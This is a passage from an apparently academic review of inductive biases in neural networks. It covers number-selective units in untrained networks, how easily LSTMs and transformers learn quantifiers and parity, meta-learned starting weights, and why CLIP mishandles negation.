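| None | Zhang and Wu | 1–30 | 336 | 12.8 |
| None | Nasr and Nieder | 0–4 | 600 | 16.9 |
| Objects | Nasr and colleagues | 1–30 | 336 | 9.6 |
| Objects | Nasr and Nieder | 0–4 | 600 | 10.5 |
| Objects | Zhang and Wu | 1–30 | 960 | about 2 |
| Objects | Zhang and Wu | 1–30 | 3,840 | 0 |
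| Objects | Brandes and colleagues | 1–30 | 16,000 | 0.39 |
| Number | Zhang and Wu | 1–30 | 4,800 | about 60 |
| Number | Brandes and colleagues | 1–30 | 16,000 | 0.05 |

The number-trained network in the last row scored 0.64 on images like those it was trained on. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among 16 numbers would give about 0.06. The network also generalised to objects it had not seen, though less well. Brandes and colleagues suggest that it represents number in a pattern of activity across many units instead of in single units with a preferred number. The difference from Zhang and Wu's 60 per cent may arise because they trained their network on all three image sets used in the test, so it could learn to ignore the differences between them.

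Nasr and Nieder added noise that makes small differences between sets harder to detect, so the shares in their two results might have been lower without it.

Two further problems with the selection would remain even in a large sample. First, the 37,632 units come from only 768 sets of weights, each applied at 49 positions, and units that share weights tend to respond alike, so thousands of selective units are not thousands of independent findings. Second, researchers define a unit's preferred number as the one with the highest average response, then plot the average for all units with that preference. This produces a peak at the preferred number even if the responses are pure noise. Noise wouldn't produce the gradual decline on both sides, but choosing the preferred number on half of the images and plotting the responses to the other half would be a fairer test.

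### Number, area and outline

A unit can also appear to represent number if it responds to a quantity that naturally varies with number. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, list area, perimeter and density as examples. They describe an experiment in which bees seemed to have learned to distinguish numbers but turned out to rely on these continuous cues. The bees' behaviour had shown patterns usually taken as signs of number processing, so the resemblance between network units and neurons isn't enough to rule out other cues.

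The control sets of the 2019 study keep total area, spacing and the outline of the group constant, though not all at once. They don't control the total length of the dots' edges. In the standard set, one dot with a radius of 7 pixels has an edge of about 44 pixels, and 16 dots have a total of about 704. In the first control set, the dots get smaller as their number grows, but the total still rises from about 123 to 491 pixels. A random filter whose positive and negative weights roughly cancel responds mainly at edges, where the brightness changes. Such filters could produce a response that rises with the number of dots without representing number. The relation between edge length and number differs between the two sets, so units that depend on edge length should fail the test once the sample is large enough.

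Nasr and Nieder checked that their trained network's judgements didn't depend on one type of image. The classifier that compared the numbers in two images was right 80 per cent of the time overall, 79.3 per cent on the control set with constant area, spacing and brightness, and 80.3 per cent on the set with varied shapes. Total area is therefore an unlikely explanation for these judgements, but the results don't rule out edge length.

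Brandes and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger that used realistic images instead of dots. The units that had seemed number-selective with dots did no better than chance at identifying the number of objects in these images. Excluding these units even improved number identification from the rest of the object-trained network. These findings suggest that the selective units mostly reflect features of dot displays, while other units carry more useful information about number.

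Researchers can measure how much each feature contributes to a response, instead of asking whether a unit ignores every feature except number. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) designed images for this purpose and gave people and deep networks the same comparison task. Applying this approach to many random networks could show whether number has any effect beyond area, density and edge length. Another improvement, proposed in the NeurIPS reviews, is to train a linear probe on the whole layer, since a network could represent number without any number-selective units.

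### What the architecture contributes and what training changes

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a convolutional architecture might itself support some estimation of number, in which case the units in the untrained network would not be absurd. There is good reason to think it does, because the network applies the same filter at every position, so each dot of a given size contributes roughly the same amount wherever it appears. Adding up these contributions gives an estimate of how much there is in the image. A random network with separate weights at each position would lack this property, so comparing the two would show how much the shared filters matter.

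Training on objects doesn't seem to increase this sensitivity to number, at least as measured by the share of selective units, but the selective units behave differently afterwards. In Nasr and Nieder's experiment, the share fell from 16.9 to 10.5 per cent, the units' preferences were spread more evenly across the numbers, and their responses varied less. Most trained units still prefer small numbers when the range tested is wider. In the 2019 study, 78 per cent preferred six dots or fewer, and only 19 units preferred 22. Nasr and Nieder compared the network only before and after training, so they couldn't tell whether the original units became more precise or new ones replaced them.

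Training on number has a much larger effect, but a trained network can still do poorly on images unlike those in its training. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time on images like those it was trained on. When the dots varied 50 per cent more in size, accuracy fell to 95.3 per cent for a single dot, 88.3 per cent for four and 36.3 per cent for 30. A network can therefore have many number-selective units and still give answers that depend partly on dot size.

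Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, found a more general sense of number in an experiment without number labels. Their network saw pairs of images showing a scene before and after an action, and had to determine whether someone had put an object in, taken one out or shaken the container. The scenes contained at most three objects, and in one version these varied in size and contrast so that overall brightness was a poor guide to their number.

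The network learned to represent each image as a point in a two-dimensional space. These points lay along a line in almost perfect order of the number of objects, up to 30. An algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels found a separate group for each number from zero to six, but the network's predictions of the action got worse when there were more than three objects. Although the training data had no number labels, distinguishing "put" from "take" requires comparing how much is there before and after. The network could therefore have learned the order of the numbers from its task, whereas random networks are not trained on any task.

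These studies bear on how newborn infants can distinguish numbers of items. Nasr and colleagues attribute this ability to mechanisms inherent in the visual system, and Kim and colleagues' result suggests that these mechanisms might not need visual experience. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* instead attributes number sense to both architecture and learning, including learning from images without labels or feedback. An untrained network can show that random connections are enough to produce some sensitivity to number, but it can't show that infants acquire theirs this way.

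### From an empty display to "none"

A unit that responds most strongly to an empty display signals the absence of everything, whereas "none" usually means the absence of a particular kind of thing. A picture of five pears contains no apples, but such a unit would respond weakly to it. To represent "no apples", a network must be able to distinguish apples from other objects, such as pears, and a network with random weights can't be expected to do that.

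The proportion units in the untrained AlexNet come somewhat closer to negation. A unit that preferred a proportion of zero white dots would respond to a display full of black ones, and so would distinguish "none of the dots are white" from "there are no dots". But white and black dots differ in pixel brightness, so random filters can separate them without representing categories, which wouldn't work for apples and pears.

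"None" also has a sharp boundary. One apple makes "there are no apples" false, and a second makes no further difference. The zero units respond less and less as dots are added, which is useful for comparing quantities but doesn't by itself separate none from some. A threshold could separate them, but the resulting "no dots" detector would only be an "at least one dot" detector with its output inverted, so it wouldn't be evidence of a concept of negation.

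A better test would use scenes with several kinds of object and check whether the same units respond to the absence of apples among pears and the absence of cups among plates. In an untrained network, the units would have to do this without having learned to recognise the objects.

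## Which quantifiers and logical functions networks learn easily

A weak architectural bias only affects how easily a network learns a concept, so tests on networks with random weights, such as those for number-selective units, can't detect it. To measure it, researchers either train networks on several artificial concepts under the same conditions and compare how fast they learn each one, or train different kinds of network on the same concept.

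Quantifiers suit such tests because human languages have words for so few of the possible ones. A quantifier is the meaning of an expression such as "every", "most" or "at least four", and it relates two sets, such as the dots in a picture and the red things in it. Linguists have proposed that no language has a single simple word for "an even number of". In *Learnability and semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) asked whether languages lack such words because their meanings are harder to learn. They trained neural networks from scratch, so familiarity with an existing language couldn't influence the results, as it might with adult volunteers.

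### Six pairs of quantifiers

The study tested three properties that linguists attribute to the simple quantifier words of all languages.

A quantifier's monotonicity describes how the truth of a sentence responds when the second set, here the red things, grows or shrinks. "At least four dots are red" is upward monotone because it stays true if more things turn red, and "at most three dots are red" is downward monotone because it stays true if fewer things are red. "At least six or at most two dots are red" is neither, since it is true when two dots are red, false when four are, and true again when six are.

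A quantifier has the property called quantity if its truth depends only on how many things fall inside and outside the two sets it relates. "At least three dots are red" has this property, but "the first three dots are red" does not, because reordering the dots can make it false.

A conservative quantifier depends only on the things that the noun names. To check whether "not all dots are red" is true, you only need to look at the dots. "Not only dots are red" isn't conservative, because it requires a red thing that isn't a dot. Linguists who defend the universal argue that "only" is an adverb and so doesn't count as a quantifier word.

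The networks were small LSTMs that read a list of up to 20 objects, one at a time, and classified a quantified sentence as true or false of them. Each object was labelled as a red dot, a dot that isn't red, a red thing that isn't a dot, or something that is neither. Each network learned two quantifiers at once, one that obeyed a universal and one that violated it, with equal numbers of true and false examples for both. The researchers ran 30 trials for each pair and recorded when accuracy on new examples rose above 95 per cent and stayed there.

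In the table, *t* is the average difference between the two learning times divided by its standard error. A negative value means the networks took less time to learn the quantifier that satisfies the universal.

| Universal | Obeys it | Violates it | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | −9.36 | < 0.001 |
| Monotonicity | at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | −15.25 | < 0.001 |
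| Quantity | at least 3 | the first 3 | −7.55 | < 0.001 |
| Quantity | at least 3 | the last 3 | −26.45 | < 0.001 |
| Conservativity | not all | not only | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Conservativity | most | more dots than red things | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The advantage for monotonicity and quantity was clear in every pair. The researchers added "the last 3" because an LSTM can forget the beginning of a long list, which might have made "the first 3" hard for reasons unrelated to quantity. The last items are easier to remember, but the networks still learned "at least 3" much sooner. Many networks never reached 95 per cent on "the last 3", so the researchers lowered the threshold to 93 per cent for this pair.

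Networks did not learn conservative quantifiers faster than non-conservative ones, but the experiment could hardly have found a difference. "Not all" is true if the label for a dot that isn't red occurs in the list, and "not only" is true if the label for a red thing that isn't a dot occurs. Swapping these two labels turns one task into the other. Random starting weights favor neither label, so on average a network must learn both tasks equally fast. *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity* (2018) made a similar point about an earlier version of the experiment. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expected no difference for this pair but thought the second pair, "most" and its non-conservative counterpart, could have turned out differently. But both tasks in the second pair also compare how often two labels occur. "Most" compares the number of red dots with the number of other dots, and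 its counterpart is equivalent to comparing the number of other dots with the number of red things that aren't dots.

Experiments with people suggest that the networks were missing grammatical information. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that adults learned an invented word for "not all" better than one for "not only" when the word appeared in sentences such as "gleeb of the circles are red". An earlier experiment without "of the" found no such difference. The difficulty of learning "not only" may therefore come from the grammatical construction, which gives the noun a special role, and the networks received no grammar. For monotonicity, the results with people agree with those from networks. Adults learned "at least 3" better than "an even number of", although some tried to match the new word to one they already knew.

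### Is it the property or the complexity?

"At least 6 or at most 2" is both non-monotone and longer to state than "at least 4", so two pairs can't show which difference slowed the networks down. In a larger study, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) automatically generated a wide range of quantifiers and calculated a degree of monotonicity for each. They found the narrowest monotone quantifier that covers the original one, then measured how much knowing whether the cover is true reveals about whether the original is true. For "between 3 and 5", the narrowest upward monotone cover is "at least 3". If that is false, so is "between 3 and 5", but if it is true, "between 3 and 5" could be true or false, so the degree is between 0 and 1. For "an even number of", the degree is almost 0, because knowing that there are at least a certain number of red dots reveals almost nothing about whether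 their number is even.

The more monotone a quantifier was, the faster the networks tended to learn it. In *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik then compared learning speed with description length, the length of the shortest formula that expresses a quantifier. Learning speed was much more closely related to monotonicity than to description length, which explained very little more once they had accounted for monotonicity.

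Description length also depends on which concepts count as basic, so calling a concept simple involves a decision about what is built in. With four true-or-false inputs, there are 65,536 possible functions. A language with nine logical operators can express each in at most eight symbols, but a language with only "or" and "not" needs up to 35. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard learning speed as a better measure because it doesn't require choosing a set of operators.

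But it does require choosing a network. They report that quantifiers have largely the same order of difficulty for LSTMs and transformers, and they propose that all sufficiently general learners share one order. They add that this can't be true without restrictions, since for any learner, another does better on some tasks. If the order is shared, it is better evidence about quantifiers than about architecture. "At least 4" may be easier for anything that learns from examples, because it has a single boundary between true and false.

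Networks' tendencies can also produce structure that was absent from the initial data. In a 2021 simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, small networks learned a quantifier from examples, and their judgements became the training examples for the next generation. The chain began with random quantifiers, which are hardly ever monotone. Over 300 generations, under many settings, the degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1. Since the first examples lacked this pattern, it must have come from the learners and the limited number of examples that each generation passed on. The simulation doesn't separate the effects of the networks' architecture from those of their starting weights or learning rule.

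### Sensitivity and stacked negations

Another measure of difficulty applies to any function with true-or-false inputs. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single changes, from true to false or the reverse, that change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. With three inputs there are eight combinations:

| Inputs that are true | Combinations | Changes that alter "and" | Changes that alter majority | Changes that alter parity |
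|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average sensitivity | | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

"And" is true only when all three inputs are true, and changing any one of them then makes it false. Each of the three combinations with two true inputs has one change that makes it true, and the other four combinations have none. That makes six changes that alter the output, an average of 0.75 across the eight combinations. Majority is true when at least two inputs are true. Parity, which extends exclusive or to any number of inputs, depends on whether the number of true inputs is odd or even. Changing any input alters parity, so its average is 3, the highest possible with three inputs.

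Stacked negations are a parity function. In "It is not true that it is not true that Paris is in France", each "not" reverses everything after it. Let *c* be +1 if the underlying claim is true and −1 if it is false. With *n* negations, the truth of the sentence is

*c* × (−1)ⁿ.

Two negations cancel, and a third reverses the sentence again. If a sentence has three places where "not" may or may not appear, adding or removing "not" at any one of them changes whether the sentence is true. The function that maps these three choices to true or false therefore has an average sensitivity of 3, the highest possible for three inputs. Ordinary sentences rarely stack more than two negations, so a language model can probably predict most text without learning the general rule.

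Sensitivity also helps explain some of the results for quantifiers, since the LSTMs learned the less sensitive ones faster. For a picture of ten dots, each either red or not, the average sensitivity of "at least 4" is 1.64. "At most 3" has the same value because it is true exactly when "at least 4" is false. The value is 3.16 for "at least 6 or at most 2", whose truth changes at two points in the count instead of one, and 10 for "an even number of".

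The same calculation does not explain the result for quantity. "The first 3" is true if the first three dots are all red, so it is an "and" of three inputs, with a sensitivity of 0.75. "At least 3" has a sensitivity of 0.70 with ten dots and 1.88 with five. The networks learned "at least 3" much sooner, although sensitivity predicts little difference with ten dots and the opposite order with five. A likely reason is that a network can count by applying the same update to every dot, while "the first 3" also requires it to keep track of position.

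### Transformers and LSTMs on the same functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, used sensitivity to compare architectures. They divided sensitivity by the number of input bits, so parity has a value of 1 and a random function has a value of about 0.5.

The researchers began with untrained networks and inputs of 20 bits. An untrained network already computes some function, because it gives one answer for every string of bits. When the researchers drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, and LSTMs computed more sensitive ones. With the smaller random weights normally used to start training, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The scale of the starting weights therefore matters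 as well as the architecture. Low sensitivity isn't necessarily a sign of useful structure, because a network that gives the same answer to every input has a sensitivity of 0.

The researchers then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. The labels followed no rule, so many different functions fitted the data equally well. Both architectures moved from less to more sensitive functions during training. By the time both fitted every label, the transformers had consistently learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Since the data were the same, this difference must come from the networks and the way they learn.

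The most informative experiment compared learning the parity of all 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of 1, with learning the parity of four particular bits, which has a sensitivity of 4/40, or 0.1. In the second task, the network had to discover which four bits mattered. Each network had 30,000 training examples.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | struggled to fit the data | did well on new strings |
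| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | did well on new strings | fitted the training data, near chance on new strings |

This is a crossed design, in which researchers train every architecture on every dataset. Each row of the results table compares architectures on the same data, and each column compares tasks within one architecture. A difference within a single row could mean that one architecture is better in general, and a difference within a single column could mean that one task is harder for every architecture. Neither explains a table in which the ranking of architectures reverses between tasks, so what an architecture learns easily must depend on how it fits the task.

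LSTMs fit full parity well because they process one bit at a time. They only have to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and flip that value at each new 1. The same method would work for stacked negations. To compute the parity of just four bits in the input, an LSTM also has to track which positions matter, while a transformer can attend to those four positions directly.

The reversal, which seems to conflict with the proposal that all general learners share one order of difficulty, appeared only with longer inputs. Both architectures learned both tasks when inputs had up to 20 bits, and the 2019 quantifier experiments used at most 20 objects. So even if LSTMs and transformers share an order of difficulty on short lists, they may not share it on long ones.

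Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the transformers' low sensitivity doesn't directly explain their success with four bits, and that they don't know why the LSTMs fail. When the length of the strings varied, the two architectures performed similarly on comparable tasks. When trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, the transformers didn't consistently learn less sensitive functions. Even on the artificial tasks, transformers memorised the training data in every run when given only 1,000 examples, and they did badly on functions of five bits out of 100.

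These transformers were also of the type used in BERT, in which every position can attend to every other. Most models that generate text are decoder-only transformers, in which a position can attend only to earlier ones. In *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers*, Hong (2025) looked for a preference for simpler representations in decoder-only transformers, but the initial results didn't provide sufficient evidence of one. So it is unclear whether the models that complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" have the same bias.

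### Why training rarely finds parity in a transformer

A transformer may be unlikely to learn a function even if it can compute it. In 2020, Hahn proved that under two simplified descriptions of attention, no transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Chiang and Cholak later found that layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers, makes this possible in principle, but transformers still did badly on parity in practice.

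*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains this by proving that any transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum, where small changes to its weights sharply increase the error. Training moves the weights in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to find such a minimum or stay there. In experiments, the minimum for parity became steeper as the inputs got longer, while the one for majority hardly changed.

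A simple way of computing parity shows why it is difficult. Attention takes weighted averages, so it can easily compute the share of bits that are 1, and an MLP block can then turn this share into an answer. For majority, the answer changes once, when the share passes one half. For parity, it changes each time the count goes up by one, so with 40 bits it reverses 40 times as the share goes from 0 to 1. Neighbouring counts differ by a share of only 1/40, so an error of that size in the average makes every parity answer wrong but affects majority only near the middle. With 200 bits, an error of 1/200 is enough. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers learned parity in much this way, with the MLP memorising which counts are odd. It links the difficulty to the larger weights and stronger curvature that these reversals require.

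This is a clear case of a weak architectural bias that gets stronger as the input grows. With one or two negations in a sentence, the zigzag has only one or two turns, so the argument gives no reason to think a transformer can't learn ordinary negation.

Small changes to the architecture also change the bias. Teney and colleagues, who also used a crossed design, tuned the nonlinear functions in small transformers and trained more than 6,000 models on combinations of seven datasets and many such functions. Even among standard functions, ReLU did better on mathematics, while GeLU, a smoother alternative, did better on ordinary text and code. Functions tuned on mathematics transferred poorly to ordinary text, but functions tuned on text worked about as well as the standard ones on mathematics.

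Their explanation resembles the one for parity. With well-suited functions, training was faster and depended less on reducing the step size towards the end, which suggests that good solutions lay in wider, less steep regions. The tuned networks also contained more circuits useful for the task before training began. But the study included only transformers, so it doesn't show whether transformers and LSTMs use different mechanisms to solve the same problem.

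### How much the starting weights can replace

If a random network already contains useful circuits, training may only need to supply the right input. Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* by leaving a transformer's layers at their random starting values and training only the parts that turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors back into tokens. These networks still learned several tasks, including modular addition, ordinary decimal addition and checking whether brackets are balanced. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. When that number is 2, modular addition is the same as exclusive or.

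This means that the layers need not learn anything for the network as a whole to do arithmetic. The network still needs the trained vectors, which are fitted to data, because without them the random layers give useless answers. When a probe finds no exclusive or in a shuffled network, as with "Alice" and "not" in Llama-2-13B, the random layers might still compute it from inputs in a more suitable form. A result of this kind is hard to classify as learned or built in, because the architecture and random weights supply the operations and the data determine which of them the network uses.

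Bencomo and colleagues tuned the starting weights of the whole network to see whether a good start could give different architectures the same inductive bias. They used 430 models across four architectures: MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

Meta-training, their method for finding a good start, repeats the following cycle:

- Take a task, such as a new logical rule with a few labelled objects.
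- Let the network take one learning step on these examples, from its current starting weights.
- Test the changed network on other objects from the same task.
- Go back to the starting weights and adjust them so that one step would have led to a smaller error.

If *θ* stands for the starting weights, the learning step produces

*θ*′ = *θ* − *α* × (gradient of the error on the examples),

and meta-training chooses *θ* and *α* so that *θ*′ does well on the test objects. The values in *α* set the size and direction of the step for each weight. The networks went through at least 10,000 rounds with four tasks in each. At the end, the researchers gave them new tasks and compared them with networks that had the same architecture but random starting weights, which could take up to 200 steps.

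On logical rules, the differences between architectures shrank after meta-training with ten labelled objects, as they had with five. Across architectures and forms of input, accuracy ranged from 0.775 to 0.859 for randomly initialized networks and from 0.935 to 0.947 for meta-trained ones. Part of this convergence may be a ceiling effect, because ten examples don't always determine the rule, which limits how accurate any network can reliably be.

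The remaining gap in recognising handwritten characters depended partly on the practice tasks. The right-hand column shows the results for networks that practised only on ancient alphabets. Guessing among 20 characters would score 0.05.

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-trained on all alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.736 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
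| Transformer | 0.119 | 0.896 | 0.554 |
| MLP | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.601 |
| LSTM | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.107 |

From a random start, the transformer was hardly better than guessing. Practice on all the alphabets brought it close to the convolutional network, but most of that gain depended on which alphabets it practiced on. It fell to 0.554 with the 12 ancient alphabets but reached 0.896 again with only five European ones. The convolutional network lost little in either case, because its structure already treats a stroke the same way wherever it appears in the image. The other architectures have to learn something similar from the practice tasks, and the LSTM hardly did.

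After meta-training, the tuned starting weights count as part of the inductive bias for the new task, but they came from data on earlier tasks. The same is true of a language model that researchers train further on a new dataset, such as the pretrained BERT that learned to handle negated sentence pairs.

A learned starting point can also make learning worse. In another experiment by Bencomo and colleagues, networks had to work out a divisor from examples of numbers and their remainders. When the networks were meta-trained on odd divisors up to 40 and tested on even ones, meta-training reduced the average squared error for every architecture. With 20 examples, the errors ranged from 5.3 to 35.4 after ten learning steps from random weights, and from 0.9 to 2.5 after one step from meta-trained weights. But when the networks were meta-trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on larger ones, the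 error was above 50 for every architecture. For an LSTM that received the numbers as bits, the error after one step with 100 examples was 112.8 from meta-trained weights and 37.6 from random ones. Plots of another LSTM from this experiment show it fitting curves like those of the divisors it was meta-trained on, even though the examples clearly came from a different divisor.

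## Why CLIP fails at negation: training captions or embedding geometry

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text, largely ignores the word "not". A search for "a dog that is not on the grass" can return pictures of dogs on grass. Some researchers attribute this to the captions CLIP learned from, and others to the way it compares captions with images, which is part of its architecture. Each group has tried to fix the cause it proposes, and both have measured their results on the same benchmark.

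### One vector per image and one per caption

CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales both vectors to a length of 1, so every image and caption is a point on the same sphere. It measures how well an image and a caption match by the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so everything that "not" contributes to the match has to be encoded in the caption's single vector.

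OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the dot product between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and lowers it for every other image-caption pair in the batch.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples. In its multiple-choice task, a model picks one of four captions for an image, such as "This image includes a dog", "This image does not include a cat" or "This image includes a dog but not a cat". On photographs from the COCO collection, CLIP picked the right caption 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On another collection, VOC2007, it was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3 per cent when it was negated.

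A score of 3 per cent, far worse than guessing, is what one would expect from a model that ignores "not". Suppose an image shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". Without the "not", only the wrong caption mentions something visible, so the model chooses it. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose captions that denied the presence of a visible object. Versions of CLIP with up to 632 million weights were no better than one with 86 million.

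Other tests give similar results. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose correctly between descriptions of faces such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person not wearing glasses". Its accuracy averaged 60.8 per cent across 40 attributes, where guessing gives 50, although the same model sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 73.4 per cent accuracy.

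Negation seems to affect image search less. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a negated statement to each query, the share of queries with the right image in CLIP's top five results fell only from 54.8 to 48.0 per cent. But the rest of the query still describes the image, so a model can find it without understanding the negated statement. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, also point out that several images may satisfy a query when the benchmark accepts only one. They had another model judge whether the top image had the right content and whether the negated object was absent.

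CLIP got the content right in 47.2 per cent of cases and both the content and the negation right in 40.3 per cent. For NegCLIP, a version trained to distinguish captions with rearranged words, the figures were 62.0 and 53.1 per cent. Among images with the right content, about 85 per cent also satisfied the negation for CLIP and 86 per cent for NegCLIP, so NegCLIP's large advantage on this test comes almost entirely from getting the content right more often.

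### What the training captions contain

Park and colleagues counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train several versions of CLIP. Only 2.91 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70 per cent, contain one. In many of these, the negation doesn't refer to anything absent from the image. One caption for a picture of ribs reads "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another is about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". People usually describe what an image shows, so their captions rarely mention what is missing.

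OpenAI trained the original CLIP on different data, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a version trained on LAION-400M, and it scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions.

What the training captions allow a model to learn seems to matter more than how rarely they contain negation. Sammani and colleagues argue that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so CLIP can do well by treating a caption as an unordered collection of words. Scarcity alone is not a convincing explanation, because 2.91 million captions is still a large number. Small transformers learned where "any" and "ever" can follow "only" from Wikipedia text with about 2,200 direct examples.

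The training objective adds another difficulty, separate from the number of negated captions and the geometry of the sphere. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) mention it in *Is CLIP ideal?* when describing how they made their training data. If one caption in a batch is "An image without a turtle", training lowers its match with all the other images, even though nearly all of them lack a turtle. More captions of this kind would partly teach CLIP to treat correct pairs as mismatches.

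### Fine-tuning on negated captions

If the training captions cause the failure, further training on better captions should help. Park and colleagues made 229,000 captions for this purpose. For most of them, a language model used an existing caption to generate the name of an object that might plausibly be in the image. A second model checked that the object was absent, and the language model then added to the caption that it was absent. The rest came from questions about images where the answer was "no".

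The researchers used these captions to train only CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 80.2 per cent on a test of choosing which of two captions, such as "There are people" and "There are no people", fits an image. It rose from 57.7 to 64.1 per cent on a test of choosing which of two parts of an image fits a negated description. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both. Accuracy on ordinary image classification fell slightly, from 62.0 to 61.0 per cent.

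Since the image encoder and the dot product stayed the same, the whole improvement came from moving captions to better points on the same sphere. The original embedding space therefore already contained better points for negated captions.

Alhamoud and colleagues used much more data, starting with about 10 million captioned images. They created two new sets of captions for them. The first added statements that particular objects were absent. The second gave each image one correct caption and three misleading ones, to train CLIP to choose between them. As a control, they also trained CLIP on the original captions. The table shows the results on COCO in per cent. For the two kinds of query, it gives the share for which the right image was among the top five.

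| Further training | Plain queries | Negated queries | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with absent objects | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus practice in choosing | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on captions that mention absent objects raised the score on negated queries by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions alone raised it by 6.5, so most of the gain came from more training on image captions in general. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the data explanation, because the original captions lowered the score and the new ones raised it, a difference of 12.6 points. The final row is harder to interpret because the training examples closely resembled the test.

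Even that model, trained on a dataset with tens of millions of new captions, has trouble with negation. Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, broke down the model's multiple-choice score by type of caption. It was right on 73.1 per cent of questions with an affirmative answer but only 33.2 per cent of those with a negated one. The second figure is a large improvement on the original CLIP's 6.6 per cent, but it is not far above guessing.

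Fine-tuning can also damage a model. After CLIP was fine-tuned to choose captions, its score for finding videos from queries without negation fell from 50.6 to 46.9 per cent. Park and colleagues report that CLIP-bnl, an earlier model trained for negation, classified 53.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 62.0 per cent for the original CLIP. Another such model, ConCLIP, places negated captions near a single point whatever object they negate. When Sammani and colleagues used it to search for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of a toilet.

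Gains on one test don't always carry over to another. Park and colleagues' model scored 29.8 per cent on the COCO multiple-choice questions when Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested it, while an unmodified CLIP of the same size scored 41.4. *Not Just What's There* (2026) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a separate module for negation, because fine-tuning risks forgetting and poor generalisation. These failures suggest that fine-tuning often teaches particular phrasings, but they don't show that a model trained on good captions from the start would have the same problem.

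### The proof that no ideal vector exists

Kang and colleagues argue that better captions could never fully solve the problem because, even with perfect encoders, no arrangement of vectors on a sphere could represent negation correctly. They conclude that retraining or fine-tuning CLIP would still leave it without the required properties.

The proof describes a simplified world with *M* concepts, such as "chair" and "penguin", that never apply to the same image. Each concept has one image and one caption, which in the ideal case share a vector *x*. No two concepts are more alike than any other two, so their vectors are spread evenly around the sphere and add up to zero. If *s* is the dot product of any two different concepts, multiplying the sum by *x* gives

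1 + (*M* − 1)*s* = 0, so *s* = −1/(*M* − 1).

The vector *n* for "not *x*" should match the images of all the other concepts and not the image of *x*. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the *n* that maximises

(the sum of *n · v* over every other concept *v*) − *n · x*.

Since all the vectors add up to zero, the other concepts add up to −*x*. The expression is then −*n · x* − *n · x*, or −2(*n · x*). This is largest when *n* = −*x*, so the best vector for "not *x*" is the opposite of *x*.

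They then check this vector against three conditions:

- A caption is less similar to its own negation than to any other caption.
- An image of *x* matches "not *x*" less well than it matches any other caption.
- Two negated captions are more similar to each other than the two plain captions are.

The third condition is needed because "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are both true of many images, while "a chair" and "a penguin" are never true of the same one. But (−*x*) · (−*y*) = *x · y*, so the negated captions are exactly as similar as the plain ones, and the third condition fails.

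### Does the third condition matter?

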